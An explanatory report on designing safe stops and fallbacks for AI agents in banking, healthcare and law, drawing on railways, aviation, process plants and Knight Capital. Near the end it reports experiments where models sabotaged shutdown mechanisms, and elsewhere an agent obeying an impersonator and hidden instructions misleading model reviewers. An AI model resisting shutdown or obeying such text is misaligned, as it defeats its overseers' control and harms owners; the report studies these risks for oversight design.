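# Safe shutdown and continuous service when AI is used in banking, healthcare and law

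## What it means to stop, and what stopping costs

Banks, hospitals and law firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen payments, check prescriptions and prepare legal papers. Some now let AI carry out this work as well as advise on it. A common safeguard is to make the system stop and wait for a person when something looks wrong. This works well when a delay does little harm, but in these sectors delays often do considerable harm because other people depend on getting the result in time.

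A bank's fraud model might hold a £20,000 transfer because the customer has never paid the recipient before. The hold saves the customer's money if the recipient is a fraudster, but if the recipient is the solicitor handling the customer's house purchase, the purchase may fall through that afternoon.

A hospital's ordering system blocks a prescription because the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. The block may prevent a dangerous reaction, but it may also keep the patient from a drug that the doctor chose knowing about the interaction.

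A law firm's AI system drafts an appeal and waits for a lawyer's approval before filing it. The lawyer is in a hearing all day, the deadline passes at midnight, and the client loses the right to appeal even though the draft had no errors.

### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending a payment or filing a document, as well as producing text. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of research on the safety and security of such systems, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that an agent works through many steps, so a minor error early on can lead to a harmful action later. Working in steps also complicates stopping, because an agent that halts after the third of five steps may leave a payment recorded in one ledger and missing from another.

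A system is fail-safe if a fault or a doubt puts it into a harmless state, usually by stopping it. In an old railway semaphore, for example, a cable holds the signal arm in the position that lets trains pass, and if the cable breaks, gravity drops the arm to "stop". A system is fail-operational if it keeps a minimum service running after a fault, because stopping would itself do harm.

The safe state is the condition a system moves to when it stops, and which condition is safe depends on the setting. An electric lock on an office door should be unlocked in a fire but locked against a burglar, so the designer has to decide in advance which state a power cut will produce. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state". Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt running systems, that the Act leaves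 open what counts as a safe state.

Engineers distinguish systems that fail by stopping from systems that fail safely. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a system fail-halt if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, halts only. It calls a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm they do is similar in size to the benefit of normal service. A payment system that fails by stopping on payday is fail-halt but not fail-safe. The paper also distinguishes an outage, which a failure causes, from a shutdown, which someone with the authority to do so orders. The difference affects who can end the interruption, though a customer waiting for wages will not notice it.

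A kill switch is a control that lets an authorised person or body switch off a system or cut its access. Authorisation is the hard part. Perez cites a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

An approval gate is a point where an automated system must wait for a person's permission before it acts. Under staged approval, people first review every action, then fewer as the record of results grows. An override is an authorised way to proceed despite a stop, and the institution usually records its use and reviews it afterwards. A fallback is whatever takes over when the system stops, whether staff, a simpler model, fixed rules or paper. The remaining service may be what Avižienis and colleagues call a degraded mode, which ranges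 from slow service to emergency service only. A fallback is of little use if the same fault disables it, as when a bank switches between two AI models from one supplier and that supplier has an outage.

Availability is the share of time in which people can use a service when they need it. The usual estimate is:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

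Availability is the time between failures (how long the system runs before it next fails) divided by that time plus the time needed to restore service. A system that runs for 1,000 hours on average and then takes one hour to repair has an availability of 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9%, which leaves about 8.8 hours a year without service. Time spent waiting for permission to restart also counts as downtime. If the system instead halts after every 100 hours of running, mostly for no good reason, and waits two hours each time for a manager to approve the restart, its availability falls to 98% and the lost time rises to about 172 hours a year.

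The availability formula gives a long-run average that ignores when outages happen. One outage of nearly nine hours on the day of a filing deadline gives the same 99.9% as about 525 one-minute interruptions spread over the year. In a May 2026 circular covering aircraft landing systems, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead describes availability as the expectation that the systems needed for a particular operation will work, so that the operation goes as planned. This definition is more useful for a court filing or surgery, though it is harder to show on a dashboard.

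### A stopped train and an aircraft in flight

A train is usually safer standing still than moving, and railway rules have long treated doubt as a reason to stop. Perez found an early example in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. Railway staff warned drivers of an obstruction with detonators, small charges that went off when a wheel ran over them. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

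On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the alarm only alerts the driver. Perez explains that the driver may then brake at once or continue to a platform and let people off there. Continuing to a platform can avoid an evacuation in a tunnel, where it is harder to get people off safely.

A stopped train needs brakes to hold it, and shutting down its engine can weaken them. On a July evening in 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters sensibly shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. No other locomotive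 was running, so the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop in place. Its safe state is on the ground, and getting there takes a crew and working controls. US regulation therefore requires that an aeroplane be capable of "continued safe flight and landing", a phrase that an early FAA circular on system design explains. The FAA circular of 2026 defines a fail-operational system as one that can complete the specified phases of an operation after any single component fails, once the aircraft has passed a designated point such as a set height above the runway. It also defines a less capable fail-passive system, which causes no significant deviation in the aircraft's path or attitude when it fails, so the pilot takes over a stable aeroplane.

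Many AI agents are at best fail-passive, meaning that they stop, leave things as they are and hand the work back. This is a reasonable design if someone is there to take over and can see how far the agent got. If nobody is there, as in an empty office at night, the work simply stops.

A regulator can ground a whole fleet without interrupting flights already under way. The order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, took effect immediately, Perez notes, but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The order gave no date for the fleet's return. The ban ended in November 2020, once the FAA had set out the corrective actions that each aircraft needed before it flew again.

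Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and a controlled stop, in which the machine winds down before the power goes off. A chemical plant may need a controlled stop because an abrupt halt can itself cause a chemical release. For an AI agent, a controlled stop would mean finishing or reversing its current step, cancelling the tasks it has already scheduled and recording what remains to be done.

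Work in a bank, hospital or court can be safe to stop at one point and unsafe to stop later. A draft appeal can safely wait on Monday, but by the evening of the deadline, holding it does the damage that the hold was supposed to prevent. An institution that adds a stop to such work therefore needs to know how long the stop remains safe and who takes over when that time runs out.

People also fail to stop things that they should. In February 2026, riders at Davis station, near Boston, walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. But stopping an escalator needlessly can throw riders off their feet. Perez argues that any law on stopping AI must weigh both risks, and his own data concern failures to stop. He used two language models to code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly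 80% of the 1,213 he retained, no stop occurred. A database of harms is unlikely to include needless stops, because they delay actions that would have been harmless. Simple arithmetic gives a first idea of how many there are.

### How many stops are false

A false stop is a stop when nothing was wrong. Plant engineers call it a spurious trip. Suppose that an institution's AI system takes 100,000 actions, of which 0.1%, or 100, are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These figures, like those in the calculations that follow, are illustrative.)

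The detector stops 90 of the 100 harmful actions. It also stops 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so 999 of its 1,089 stops, or 92%, are false.

Most of the stops are false, even though the detector is decent, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. A small error rate on the harmless actions therefore produces far more stops than a high catch rate on the harmful ones. Catching more harmful actions would hardly change the proportion, since a detector that caught all 100 would still make 999 false stops out of 1,099, or 91%. The proportion depends mainly on how often the detector flags harmless actions. With the catch rate still at 90%, that rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of all stops to be genuine. Process plants reduce false shutdowns by requiring several redundant sensors to agree before the plant shuts down.

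A detector's usefulness depends as much on how common harmful actions are as on the detector itself. If 1% of actions are harmful instead of 0.1%, the same detector makes 900 correct stops and 990 false ones, which most managers would accept. A detector can therefore look far better in a supplier's test, on a sample with a high rate of fraud, than it does at the bank a month later.

An AI agent's work is more likely to be stopped by mistake, because one task contains many actions. If each step of a harmless task has a 1% chance of a false flag, and the flags are independent, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of at least one false stop, and a 50-step task has a nearly 40% chance. A detector that rarely interrupts single payments may therefore interrupt long tasks more often than users will tolerate.

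All this assumes that the rates are known and constant, that errors occur independently and that every action is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. None of these assumptions holds well in practice. An institution seldom knows its true rate of harm, because some of the harmful actions that slip through are never discovered. Fraudsters change their methods once they learn what triggers a hold. Errors also cluster. Avižienis and colleagues call failures that arise from similar errors, typically with a shared cause, common-mode failures. An example would be a faulty software update that flags every payment to one large employer's staff. The 999 false stops would be a nuisance if spread over a year, but an outage if they all happened within an hour.

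Stops also affect the people who review them. In this example eleven of every twelve stops are false, and a reviewer who learns this has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Perez summarises research on human oversight which finds that people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and that they become less vigilant when a process rarely requires them to act, so a reviewer who approves almost every case can start to approve them all.

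### How long a stopped case waits

At five minutes each, the 1,089 stops take about 91 hours of a reviewer's time, about 83 of them on false stops. The waiting may be a larger problem. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a basic model for this called M/M/1. The two Ms stand for random arrivals and random service times, and the 1 stands for a single server, here one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival.

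If *a* cases arrive in an average hour and the reviewer can finish *s* cases in an hour, the mean wait before review starts is:

mean wait in hours = *a* ÷ (*s* × (*s* − *a*))

A reviewer who needs five minutes a case on average can finish 12 an hour, which gives the following results.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean wait before review | Mean number of cases waiting or under review |
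|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 3 |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 11 |
| 12 or more | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 6 cases an hour to 10 adds 20 minutes to the average wait, and one more case an hour adds another 30, because cases arrive unevenly. At 10 an hour, the reviewer is idle for a sixth of the time but can't use that time to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. About one case in nine at that rate waits for more than an hour, much longer than the average.

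The table suggests that sending more work to a reviewer who is idle for a sixth of the day would be a mistake, because that idle time keeps the wait short. With 11 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the mean wait from 55 minutes to less than a minute and a half. With one reviewer, the wait falls by more than half if a better detector reduces false stops enough to bring arrivals down from 11 to 10 an hour.

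If the 100,000 actions come in over 100 working hours, the detector stops about 10.9 of them an hour. With one reviewer, the people affected would wait 49 minutes on average, and nine in ten of them would have done nothing to justify the wait.

M/M/1 is a simple model with strong assumptions. It assumes that average rates are steady, arrivals are independent of each other, cases wait as long as necessary, and review times vary randomly according to an exponential distribution. The last assumption has a large effect on the predicted wait. Suppose that nine reviews in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 32, because somebody has to telephone the customer. The average is still five minutes, but at 10 cases an hour the mean wait rises from 25 minutes to 53. If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean wait would be about 12 minutes.

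The model breaks down most seriously when requests arrive together. Suppose a human reviewer receives 60 requests over an eight-hour day, or 7.5 an hour. If they arrive at random times, the formula gives a mean wait of about eight minutes. If the same reviewer receives all 60 at nine in the morning, because 60 agents have lost contact with the same database and each asks what to do, the mean wait is almost two and a half hours and the last request waits for nearly five.

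Bursts of this kind are normal in automated systems because many copies of the same software respond to the same event in the same way, as driverless taxis did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A staffing plan based on average demand will fail when something goes wrong on a large scale. A sounder plan would be to estimate the largest burst a single cause could produce, and to decide beforehand which cases go first and which move to a fallback without waiting for a person.

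### When an approval gate pays for itself

Qi and colleagues note that additional safeguards can reduce catastrophic failures but may also make an agent less useful or more expensive. For an approval gate, a simple rule puts figures on the trade-off. The gate is worth having if:

probability of harm × size of the harm × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of review and delay

If an action has a 0.001 probability of causing £50,000 of harm, and a reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, review prevents an expected £40 of harm per action. Requiring review before every action therefore saves money if the review and the delay together cost less than £40 per action.

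If the reviewer's time costs £60 an hour, a five-minute review costs £5, which leaves £35 for delay before the gate loses money. Suppose each minute of delay costs £1. At 10 cases an hour, an action spends 30 minutes in the queue and under review, so the total cost is £35 and the gate saves money. At 11 cases an hour, with the risk unchanged, the time doubles to 60 minutes, the total cost rises to £65, and the gate loses money.

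The rule also helps an institution decide where to place a gate. In the earlier example, about 8% of the actions the detector flags are harmful, so reviewing each one is worth up to roughly £3,300. Only 10 of the 98,911 actions it lets through are harmful, so reviewing one of those is worth about £4. That is less than five minutes of the reviewer's time costs, even before counting any delay. On these figures, the institution should review only the flagged actions and accept that some harm will get past. Reviewing every action would take more than 8,300 hours.

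The limit is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. An institution's estimate of the probability of harm may be off by a factor of ten in either direction, which alone could put the limit anywhere from £4 to £400. The reviewer's catch rate is also uncertain, and it probably falls when a long queue makes the reviewer hurry. If the catch rate is 40% instead of 80%, the limit drops to £20.

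The rule also leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing harmless actions. If reviewers refuse 1% of them and each refusal costs £500, the gate costs another £5 per harmless action on average. The rule treats delay as costing the same amount every minute, but many delays cost nothing for hours and then a great deal at once, as with the appeal in the opening example, which loses nothing until midnight.

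Requests that arrive together also change this calculation. In the burst of 60, the average action takes over 150 minutes to clear. At £1 a minute, plus the reviewer's £5, the gate costs about £158 an action, nearly four times the £40 it is worth. An institution could reasonably keep such a gate on ordinary days and have an override or a fallback ready for bursts. However, a burst may also mean that the probability of harm has risen, in which case the £40 estimate is too low.

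The rule also adds up harms and benefits as if they all fell on one party, which is a problem when they fall on different parties. A bank that has to refund victims of fraud gains directly from holding a suspicious payment, while the customer whose honest payment is late bears most of the harm from the delay. If the bank considers only its own losses, it will stop too many payments. A software firm that sells an agent on its speed has the opposite incentive, to have the agent stop too rarely.

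Some harms do not fit the money rule. Avižienis and colleagues define a catastrophic failure as one whose harm exceeds the benefit of normal service by orders of magnitude, "or even incommensurably", meaning that the two share no common scale. A hospital can put a price on five minutes of a pharmacist's time, but it cannot do the same for a death from the wrong drug or from the right drug given too late. Where both errors can kill, the money rule offers little help, and the hospital has to compare how many patients the gate protects with how many it harms by making them wait.

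## Process plants and railways that stop themselves

Process plants face a similar problem, because people can die when a plant fails to shut down and also when it shuts down needlessly. IEC 61511, the international standard for these plants' automatic shutdown systems, therefore requires designers to set a maximum rate of false stops. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, the safety consultant Fan Ye (2020) writes that engineers often ignore this requirement. They concentrate on whether the system will act when needed, and the standard gives them no formula for calculating the rate of false stops.

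### From sensor to safe state

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts down a process when a measurement crosses a limit. It is separate from the controls that run the plant day to day. Lundteigen and Rausand's university slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank. The ordinary controls regulate how fast it fills, but if they open a valve by mistake the tank may overflow, so the plant adds a second system solely to prevent overflow.

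Ye's example is a pipeline in which the upstream section can withstand 139 bar and the downstream section only 48. The shutdown works as follows:

1. Three sensors measure the pressure.
2. A logic solver, which is a dedicated controller, compares the readings with the limit. If at least two of the three have reached 48 bar, it orders a shutdown.
3. Two shutdown valves, one after the other on the same pipe, close. Either can stop the flow alone.
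4. The pipeline is now in its safe state, with no flow to raise the pressure, and stays there until someone restarts it.

In most plants, a loss of power or signal also sends the process to its safe state, though Perez notes that the standard does not require this. This design makes the system fail-safe, but it causes a false stop whenever a wire breaks.

The design exposed an attack in 2017, when investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. The attackers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers. According to Perez, the malware was discovered only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

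### Four ways to arrange the sensors

The second valve in Ye's pipeline makes it safer but also gives it another way to stop by mistake. One working valve is enough to stop the flow in an emergency, but both must stay open in normal operation. Sensors involve the same trade-off, which a designer can settle by choosing how many must detect a problem before the flow stops.

The standard approximations use four symbols:

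- λ (lambda) is how many times a year, on average, one sensor fails silently, so that it would not report a dangerous pressure.
- T is the time in years between proof tests, in which staff check that the sensor still works.
- s is how many times a year one sensor wrongly reports danger.
- r is the time in years that staff need to repair a sensor that has done so.

Suppose λ is 0.01 per year, T is one year, s is 0.1 per year and r is 24 hours, or about 0.0027 years. The table gives the rate of false stops and the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the sensors do not respond when needed.

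| Sensors that must report danger | Failure on demand | Result | False stops a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | λT/2 | 0.005, or 1 in 200 | s | 0.1, or one in 10 years |
| Either of two | (λT)²/3 | 0.000033, or 1 in 30,000 | 2s | 0.2, or one in 5 years |
| Both of two | λT | 0.01, or 1 in 100 | 2s²r | 0.000055, or one in about 18,000 years |
| Any two of three | (λT)² | 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 | 6s²r | 0.00016, or one in about 6,000 years |

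The formulas for failure on demand are averages over the time between tests, T. The chance that a sensor has silently failed by a time *t* after its last test is about λ*t*, which averages λT/2 over the whole interval. An either-of-two arrangement fails only if both sensors have failed, which has a chance of (λ*t*)² and an average of (λT)²/3. A both-of-two arrangement fails if either sensor has failed, so its average is double that of a single sensor, or λT. A two-of-three arrangement fails if any of its three pairs of sensors has failed, which gives 3(λ*t*)² and an average of (λT)².

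If either of two sensors can stop the plant alone, false stops occur at a rate of 2s. If both must agree, one has to report falsely (at a rate of 2s) and the other has to do the same before staff repair the first (a chance of s × r), so the rate is 2s²r. If two of three sensors must agree, any of the three can report falsely first (at a rate of 3s) and either of the other two can do so before the repair (a chance of 2sr), so the rate is 6s²r.

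On these figures, a plant with two-of-three voting is 50 times less likely to miss a real emergency than one with a single sensor, and about 600 times less likely to stop needlessly. One dead sensor cannot prevent a shutdown, because the other two can still trigger it, and one faulty sensor cannot cause a shutdown, because that takes two votes. Either-of-two voting is a third as likely as two-of-three to miss an emergency, but it stops the plant needlessly every five years. Both-of-two voting almost never stops the plant needlessly, but it misses twice as many emergencies as a single sensor.

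The 6,000-year figure is suspiciously high, partly because of the 24-hour repair time. A single false vote does not stop the plant, so staff have to notice it in some other way, and until they do, one more false vote will cause a shutdown. The refining magazine PTQ (2024) printed alternative formulas, intended only for comparing arrangements, in which a false vote in effect remains until the next proof test, half a year later on average. With the same sensors, these formulas give one false stop in about 42 years. Voting therefore prevents false stops much better if an alarm alerts staff whenever the sensors disagree.

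The table also covers only the sensors. A shutdown needs the logic and the valves to work too, so a system with three good sensors connected to one unreliable valve is still unreliable.

### When the sensors fail together

The table assumes that sensors fail independently. In practice one technician may miscalibrate all three, or the same cold night may freeze them all. Engineers represent this with a fraction β (beta), the share of failures that affect every sensor at once. Ye's formulas for two-of-three voting then become:

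failure on demand = ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

false stops a year = 6((1 − β)s)²r + βs

If β is 10%, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of failure on demand rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700. False stops rise from one every 6,000 years to one every 99 years. Shared failures then account for most of the risk of a missed emergency and nearly all of the false stops.

The last term in each formula is β times the figure for a single sensor. If β is 10%, the plant therefore cannot do more than ten times better than one sensor, however many identical sensors it installs. Once it has three, reducing β, for instance by using sensors that work on different principles, usually makes more sense than buying a fourth.

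These formulas are simplified. The full formulas in the wider standard IEC 61508, set out in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), also count failures that the equipment detects for itself, with a separate β for them. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) uses a shorter version that adds β times the single-sensor figure to the result in the table. With the numbers used here, this version gives almost the same answer.

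The same reasoning applies when one AI system reviews another's work. Suppose an AI agent makes a harmful error in 1 task in 100 and the reviewer misses 1 error in 10. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the kind of error, 1 task in 1,000 goes wrong. Now suppose both are built on the same model, and half of the agent's errors come from something the model consistently gets wrong, such as how to count days towards a filing deadline. The reviewer makes the same mistakes, so it passes all of those errors, and it still misses 1 in 10 of the rest. About 1 task in 180 goes wrong, and the reviewer catches 45% of errors instead of 90%.

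The one-half is an assumption, and an institution would have to measure its own figure by giving the reviewer errors the agent has actually made and counting how many the reviewer passes. Invented errors would probably make the reviewer look better than it is, because many of them would fall outside the blind spot it shares with the agent. Three copies of one model voting two-of-three have the same weakness, and a wrong answer from all three looks more convincing than one from a single copy. A hidden instruction in a document that misleads one copy may also mislead the others.

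A reviewer built on another company's model should share fewer of the agent's errors, though perhaps not many fewer, since developers train their models on much of the same material. A fixed limit on the size of a payment, or a person who checks the original document, has less in common with the agent. For his incident study, Perez had models from rival laboratories each classify the cases without seeing the other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. He did not take agreement as proof that the models were right, but he used the disagreements to identify which cases needed a further decision.

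### Why restarting is dangerous

A false stop in a plant interrupts production and also forces a restart, which can be dangerous. On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after a maintenance outage. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours while none flowed out. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that an operator had closed the valve that should have sent liquid on to storage.

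Shortly after one o'clock the liquid in the tower was 48 metres deep, while the control system showed 2.4 metres and falling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the tower had no automatic device to stop the filling. The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, and its weight forced open three relief valves, which for six minutes discharged into a drum with a chimney open to the air. Liquid shot out of the chimney and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. All those killed were in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

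The alarm should have made up for the faulty indicator. They were separate instruments, but both depended on the refinery's maintenance programme, which CSB found had let equipment run until it failed. Poor maintenance can therefore make even different kinds of instruments fail together, and no choice of sensor removes that risk.

Start-up also involves tasks that staff seldom perform, in conditions that are unusual for the plant. The control screen at Texas City did not show clearly that more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it. The operators were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and managers had not assigned the extra operator that a staffing assessment had recommended. Most earlier start-ups of the unit had also produced high liquid levels in the tower, and the company had not investigated them.

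The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), calls start-up "a particularly vulnerable time". A CSB digest cites an industry estimate that safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. But that estimate goes back to a 1992 survey of large property losses. The digest also cites a 2010 study that found half of the safety incidents in refining happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

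A plant that has stopped can also become dangerous if nobody watches it. In 2002 a chemical company in Pascagoula, Mississippi, had left a distillation column shut down for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of a raw material inside. Staff believed they had isolated the column, but steam leaked through the valves and heated the material until it exploded, injuring three workers. The US Chemical Safety Board recommends that plants keep monitoring temperature and pressure in equipment on standby, and empty the equipment if it will be on standby too long.

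False stops are therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance. According to Ye, each one adds a restart in which people can make mistakes, and operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it. A plant with 100 shutdown functions, each using a single sensor like the one in the earlier example, would have about ten false stops a year. Two-of-three voting would cut that to about one, even if 10% of failures had a shared cause.

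### Signals that fail to red

Railways build the same preference for stopping into their signals. A track circuit sends an electric current through the rails of one section of line, and this current keeps the section's entrance signal clear. When a train enters, its wheels short the circuit and the signal turns red. The signal also turns red if the power fails and, in many cases, if a rail breaks. Perez describes how a train crew can use this in an emergency by clipping a wire across both rails. The system then treats the section as occupied and turns its signals red without anyone else having to decide.

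A red signal can therefore mean that a train is ahead, that the rail is broken or that the circuit has failed, and the driver cannot tell which. If drivers had to wait for a technician at every red signal, one failed circuit would close the line. Many railways therefore let a driver stop at certain automatic signals on plain track and then proceed slowly enough to halt short of any obstruction. United States rules call this restricted speed and require the driver to be able to stop within half the distance he can see. At a junction, where another train may cross, he normally needs permission from the signaller or dispatcher. The 1898 detonator rule followed the same pattern.

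Stop-and-proceed works because the driver can look for hazards himself when the signal fails, and the low speed gives him time to do so. An AI system that loses contact with its fraud check could similarly continue making small payments to familiar recipients and hold the rest. Working more slowly would make the system safer only if it also had another way to detect trouble and could still reverse the payment.

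Stopping a train also endangers the one behind it. Before radio, the Metropolitan Railway's rules required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators on the track to warn the next driver. As trains got faster, guards could no longer walk far enough in time. Crews now call the signaller or use the clip.

Passengers on a stopped train also need to know what is happening. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez points out that the alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it.

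### Who may stop and who may restart

Perez distinguishes four types of stop by what makes each one difficult.

| Type | Example | Main difficulty | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Someone has to act, but the hazard is visible and stopping is generally safe | Anyone present |
| Sequenced | Process plant | An abrupt stop can cause the release that it was meant to prevent | Qualified operators, regulators and courts |
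| Networked | Railway | Stopping one train affects the others | Passengers can raise an alarm, while drivers and controllers can also order a stop |
| Distributed | AI agent | Stopping one part may leave the rest running, and the agent may work around the stop | Developer, user organisation and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |

The person who notices a danger in a plant may not have the authority to shut the plant down. US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators and gives other employees only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California gave all refinery employees the right to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. But authority does not help if the operator misreads the warning. At a DuPont plant in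 La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar fault, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

Railways have given more people the authority to stop operations. The 1898 rules required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction to carry detonators, which any of them could use to stop a train. Giving more people this authority also leads to false stops. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

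Perez's clearest examples of restarts come from aviation. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 until operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. As with the 737 MAX, the aircraft could return to service before the accident investigation finished, but only after a specific repair. The Texas City unit would not have met this requirement, because BP started it despite earlier reports of faults in the level indicator, a sight glass and a pressure control valve.

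An AI agent is harder to stop because its parts often belong to different companies. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the organisation using the agent cuts off one tool, the program may try another.

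An agent may also resist being shut down. Perez cites an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The experimenters had deliberately made shutdown conflict with the task. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the rarer problems, at roughly 16%. Perez concludes that a stop should rely on controls the agent cannot change, such as the power to revoke its passwords and digital keys. Even a complete stop does not undo sent messages, completed payments or altered records, so someone still has to find them and decide which to reverse.

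## Stock trading after Knight Capital in 2012 and the halts of August 2015

Stock markets have had costly examples of stopping too late and of stopping too often. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital let a faulty program trade for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. On 24 August 2015, automatic safeguards paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, mostly while prices were recovering from their lows.

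### The 45 minutes at Knight Capital

Knight carried out about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how SMARS failed. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

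The trouble began with Power Peg, an old function in SMARS that kept sending small orders until a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

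In 2012 Knight prepared new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

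At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the missing code before it cost the firm money, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

At 9:30 the eighth server began sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded when the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information, so the server kept sending more. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order.

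When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

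Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting to the previous version is a common fallback when a new one seems to fail, but Knight's previous version contained Power Peg, and further orders activated it on those seven servers too.

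Knight had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks by the time the orders stopped at about 10:15. It had bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold across 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought across the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors also gained or lost money, because the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

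If the loss grew evenly, Knight lost about $10 million a minute. SMARS handled about 1% of US share trading, so switching it off for ten minutes would have inconvenienced many customers. But Knight had other systems for sending orders, and the customers had other brokers. Even a manager who saw only a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault would have had good reason to disconnect SMARS. Knight had no procedure for weighing the possible loss against the disruption to customers.

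### What a US broker must check before an order leaves

Knight was already subject to a rule intended to prevent this. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, dates from November 2010 and had applied to Knight since July 2011. It covers brokers that have direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or with their own money. As the SEC explains it, such a broker needs controls reasonably designed to:

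- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- block orders that are clearly mistaken in price or size, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- ensure that orders comply with other regulations.

The broker must also keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

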